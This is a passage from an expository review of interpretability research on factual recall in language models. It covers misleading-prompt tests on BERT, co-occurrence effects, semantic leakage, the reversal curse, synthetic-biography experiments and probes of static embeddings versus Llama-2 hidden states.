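| Correct for another subject | Somalia? Munich is located in __ | 20.6 | 48.3 | 44.7 |
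| One of BERT's own top wrong answers | Prussia? Munich is located in __ | 30.1 | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | – | 28.1 | 41.2 | 98.4 |

A single well-chosen word was enough to make BERT miss nearly every birthplace it had gotten right, which suggests that many of those answers were weak guesses. For one-to-one facts, about 70% of correct answers stayed correct even when the word was one of BERT's strongest competing answers. This agrees with LAMA, where one-to-one relations gave the best evidence that BERT knows something specific to each subject.

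A model can be misled and still store the fact, though. When GPT-J repeated falsehoods from its prompt, the true answer was often still readable at the subject. The experiment with misleading words measures the strength of the stored link relative to the influence of a word in the prompt.

### Does co-occurrence cause the answers?

All these failures are compatible with a model that relies on word counts, but none of them measures the counts. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, measured them in Wikipedia and a collection of books, the text that BERT was trained on. Retraining BERT on altered text would measure a count's effect directly, but it is expensive, so they estimated the effect from the existing model.

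For each subject, they took the object that appears with it in the most sentences and compared it with the runner-up. Let Y be 1 if the model predicts the object, X be 1 for the top object and 0 for the runner-up, and z be the rough size of the count. Then

effect = sum over z of [P(Y = 1 | X = 1, z) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0, z)] P(z)

They used ParaRel's templates and 194 "anti-patterns", which call for the same kind of object but express a different relation. For "X works in the field of Y", one anti-pattern is "X invented the field of Y". If a model's answer didn't depend on the relation, it would be the same for both.

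If an object was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text, this raised its chance of being the model's answer by 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base and 19.8 for BERT-large. Being the most frequent object for the template raised the chance by 12.4 points for BERT-base and 9.3 for BERT-large. Having the exact sentence in the training text raised it by only 3.0 and 4.1 points, so recall of whole sentences explains little.

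Some of the 18.5-point effect may come from the model knowing the relation, not ignoring it. France may be the country mentioned most often with Paris, and it is also the correct completion of "Paris is the capital of", so a model that knew every capital would show a positive effect on the ordinary templates. Only the anti-patterns can distinguish this knowledge from reliance on co-occurrence, but the published figure combines both kinds of prompt. The estimate also assumes that the study's causal model of facts, text and predictions omits nothing important, which the researchers acknowledge they can't test.

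### What do later models do?

The scores above don't apply to current models, some of which are thousands of times larger, and which have had extensive training in answering questions. This is clearest for negation, which even BERT learned after training on labelled examples.

Sensitivity to irrelevant words has lasted longer. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) tested 13 leading models of the time for what they call semantic leakage, where an irrelevant detail, such as someone's favourite colour, influences what the model writes about them. They found significant leakage in all of them, and in languages other than English. Their test is looser than Kassner and Schütze's, because it doesn't require a wrong word to displace a fact that the model knows.

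Rewordings still change the answers of larger models too, and co-occurrence still matters, since it goes along with more faithful linear relational embeddings.

### The reversal curse

"Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" state the same fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts like this one in one order and asked about them in the other. The people were fictional, so the models couldn't have seen the facts in earlier training.

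Each set had 30 facts, with 30 wordings of each. The wordings varied freely but always kept the name and the description in the same order. The training data also included other people whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that a fact may be turned around. These are the scores of the largest GPT-3 model on new questions, in percent:

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
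|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the researchers taught a model facts that began with a name, then gave it the rest of a fact and asked for the name, the correct name was no more probable than another name from the training data. Other GPT-3 sizes, Llama-1 and a model trained on a larger dataset failed in the same way. Yet a model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the difficulty lies in recalling the fact from the weights.

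Berglund and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities they asked about, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled than the experiment, since nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders GPT-4's training text stated these facts. Its training to protect people's privacy might also have made it withhold some names, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

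The result counts against the simplest version of the co-occurrence explanation, because co-occurrence has no direction. If Hawthorne's name and *Abyssal Melodies* appear together in 30 sentences, that count is the same whichever one you start from. A model that merely linked words that appear together should therefore answer equally well in both directions. GPT-3 learned only a link from the words that came first to the words that came later.

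This fits Chughtai and colleagues' explanation of the failure, and suggests that the model stores the two directions as separate associations, perhaps in different weights. Anyone asking where a left-to-right model stores a fact should therefore specify which part of the fact comes first.

The curse depends heavily on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks, reached about 80% on invented facts where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

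BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so the reversal curse should affect it less. "Large Language Diffusion Models", the 2025 paper that introduced LLaDA, reported that this model, which is also trained to predict hidden words, was better than GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem.

The problem remains for ordinary left-to-right training. Golovneva and colleagues say it persists even with trillions of words of training text, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order. In 2026, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* still listed it as one way language models differ from databases. Current models can often recall well-known facts in both directions, but that may only be because their training text included both orders.

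### Attaching a fact to a name

Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure in models trained from scratch on synthetic data. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li used such data to find out when a model can retrieve a fact from a person's name at all.

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1" trained a model on biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. The model was then taught to answer questions about half of the people and tested on the other half. When each person had only one biography with fixed wording, the model could recite the text but failed almost all the questions. When each person had several biographies with varied wording and sentence order, it answered most of the questions correctly.

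Linear probes showed why. When the model had trained on varied biographies of each person, a probe could read the employer from the hidden state at the person's name, even when the model had seen only the name. When it had trained on a single biography of each person, a probe could read the employer only just before the text mentioned it, after the model had processed the preceding sentences. The model had tied the employer to all of that preceding text rather than to the person.

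Invented biographies rule out some of the shortcuts that affect tests of BERT. A random name doesn't help predict a random employer, and guessing the most common answer helps little. The name and employer appear together in both versions of the training text, but the model can answer questions after training on only one of them. Co-occurrence alone is therefore not enough, and the variety of contexts matters.

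The probe result also shows that the same fact can be located at the name in one model and near the end of a memorized passage in another, even when both models have the same architecture. Training on varied text about a few people made it easier to retrieve facts about others who had only one biography each. This suggests that the model had learned to attach details to names in general.

### How much do the layers add to word vectors?

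Probing static embeddings, which record only which words appear near one another, shows how much a probe could find from co-occurrence alone. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static embeddings to test a result by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had read the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from the hidden states of Llama-2.

The data covered 39,585 places and 37,539 people. Barenholtz gave Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B each name on its own and trained linear probes on the hidden state at its last token. For GloVe, a standard set of static vectors, he averaged the vectors of the words in each name. He did the same with the two models' own starting vectors. The scores are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The best layer was 24 of 32 in every case except Pythia's dates, where it was 28.

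| What the probe reads | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Pythia, starting vectors | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia, best layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2, starting vectors | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2, best layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Word vectors thus account for more than half of the models' scores. The layers add 0.18 to 0.24 to the starting vectors' score in Pythia and 0.26 to 0.35 in Llama-2.

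Barenholtz argues that this gain comes mostly from locating places roughly. Predicting locations from each place's country alone would give an R² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlated with the real ones at only 0.35, so its probe found little resembling a detailed map. When he left a continent out of the probes' training data, every probe's predictions for places there were less accurate than using their average location for all of them.

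However, sorting places by country does matter for the question of stored facts. The link between Cork and Ireland is a factual association, and the improvement over the layers may come largely from recalling such associations. The weak order within countries counts against the separate claim that the model has an internal map.

Barenholtz's second comparison is harder to answer. He used vectors that belong to Wikipedia articles, so that the city of Cork has a different vector from the material. These are also fixed records of co-occurrence, but for a known place or person. On the places and people that have such a vector, the scores were:

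| | Latitude | Longitude | Median error for places | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the name, same source | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, best layer | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, best layer | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² for places and come close to Llama-2's for dates, but their typical error for places is twice Pythia's. A few very bad predictions can strongly affect R², so two readouts with the same R² can differ a good deal in how accurately they place a typical town.

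The article vectors also have an advantage, because someone has already identified the right Cork, while a language model has to do that itself from the name. Much of what the model's lower layers contribute may therefore be working out which entity the name refers to and collecting that entity's associations. This is close to what Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment, and it requires only associations.

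Llama-2 does seem to hold some finer geographic information that GloVe lacks. Barenholtz removed everything in the model's hidden states at layer 24 of 32 that a linear map could predict from the country. A new probe then ordered places within countries by latitude with a correlation of 0.55. When he also removed what GloVe could predict, the correlation fell only to 0.46.

The comparison concerns numbers such as latitude and uses a prompt that contains no question. It shows that a probe can succeed on new subjects without any representation of a relation, but it doesn't test whether a model can tell one relation from another. It also doesn't bear on the results of the intervention test, because it doesn't change the hidden states while the model is running.

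### Are the two explanations alternatives?

Guessing from a name's sound or from the template is different from knowing a fact. Someone who guesses from the name that Ceccaldi speaks Italian has no information about Ceccaldi, and would give the same answer for anyone with a similar name.

A link between "Ireland" and "Dublin" is different, since Dublin appears near Ireland in texts largely because it is the capital, and a language model can learn this only from text. Saying that the model learned the link from co-occurrence explains how the fact got into the weights, but not what the weights now do with it. The disagreement is about whether the model has anything beyond f and g.

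Many experiments that seem to show a relation can't rule out co-occurrence. When Wang and colleagues moved the state for "capital of" into a prompt about another country in Mistral-7B, the model usually named that country's capital. A model with only f and g could do the same, because the moved state would make capitals more likely and the country's name would make its own cities, language and currency more likely. The subject heads and relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B work roughly this way. Changing the relation is a demanding test only if both relations take the same kind of object.

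Some models clearly learn more than word co-occurrence. Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer transformers learned 16 relations whose objects came from a single pool, with every fact drawn at random. A frame therefore could not favour the right kind of object, and a subject's name was equally associated with all of its attributes. Learning those facts requires a term that combines subject and relation. In Pythia, the heads that draw on both could supply such a term, and so could LLaDA's lower layers, which already mix the two at the subject's tokens.

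For pretrained models, real people like Ann and Ben would make a sharper test than countries and capitals. Researchers could collect pairs of people whose places of birth and death are reversed, and keep the pairs for which the model gets all four places right. They could then take the state that carries "died in" from a prompt about a third person and insert it into prompts asking where Ann and Ben were born. If the model combines the relation with the subject, the same state should change Ann's answer to Paris and Ben's to London.
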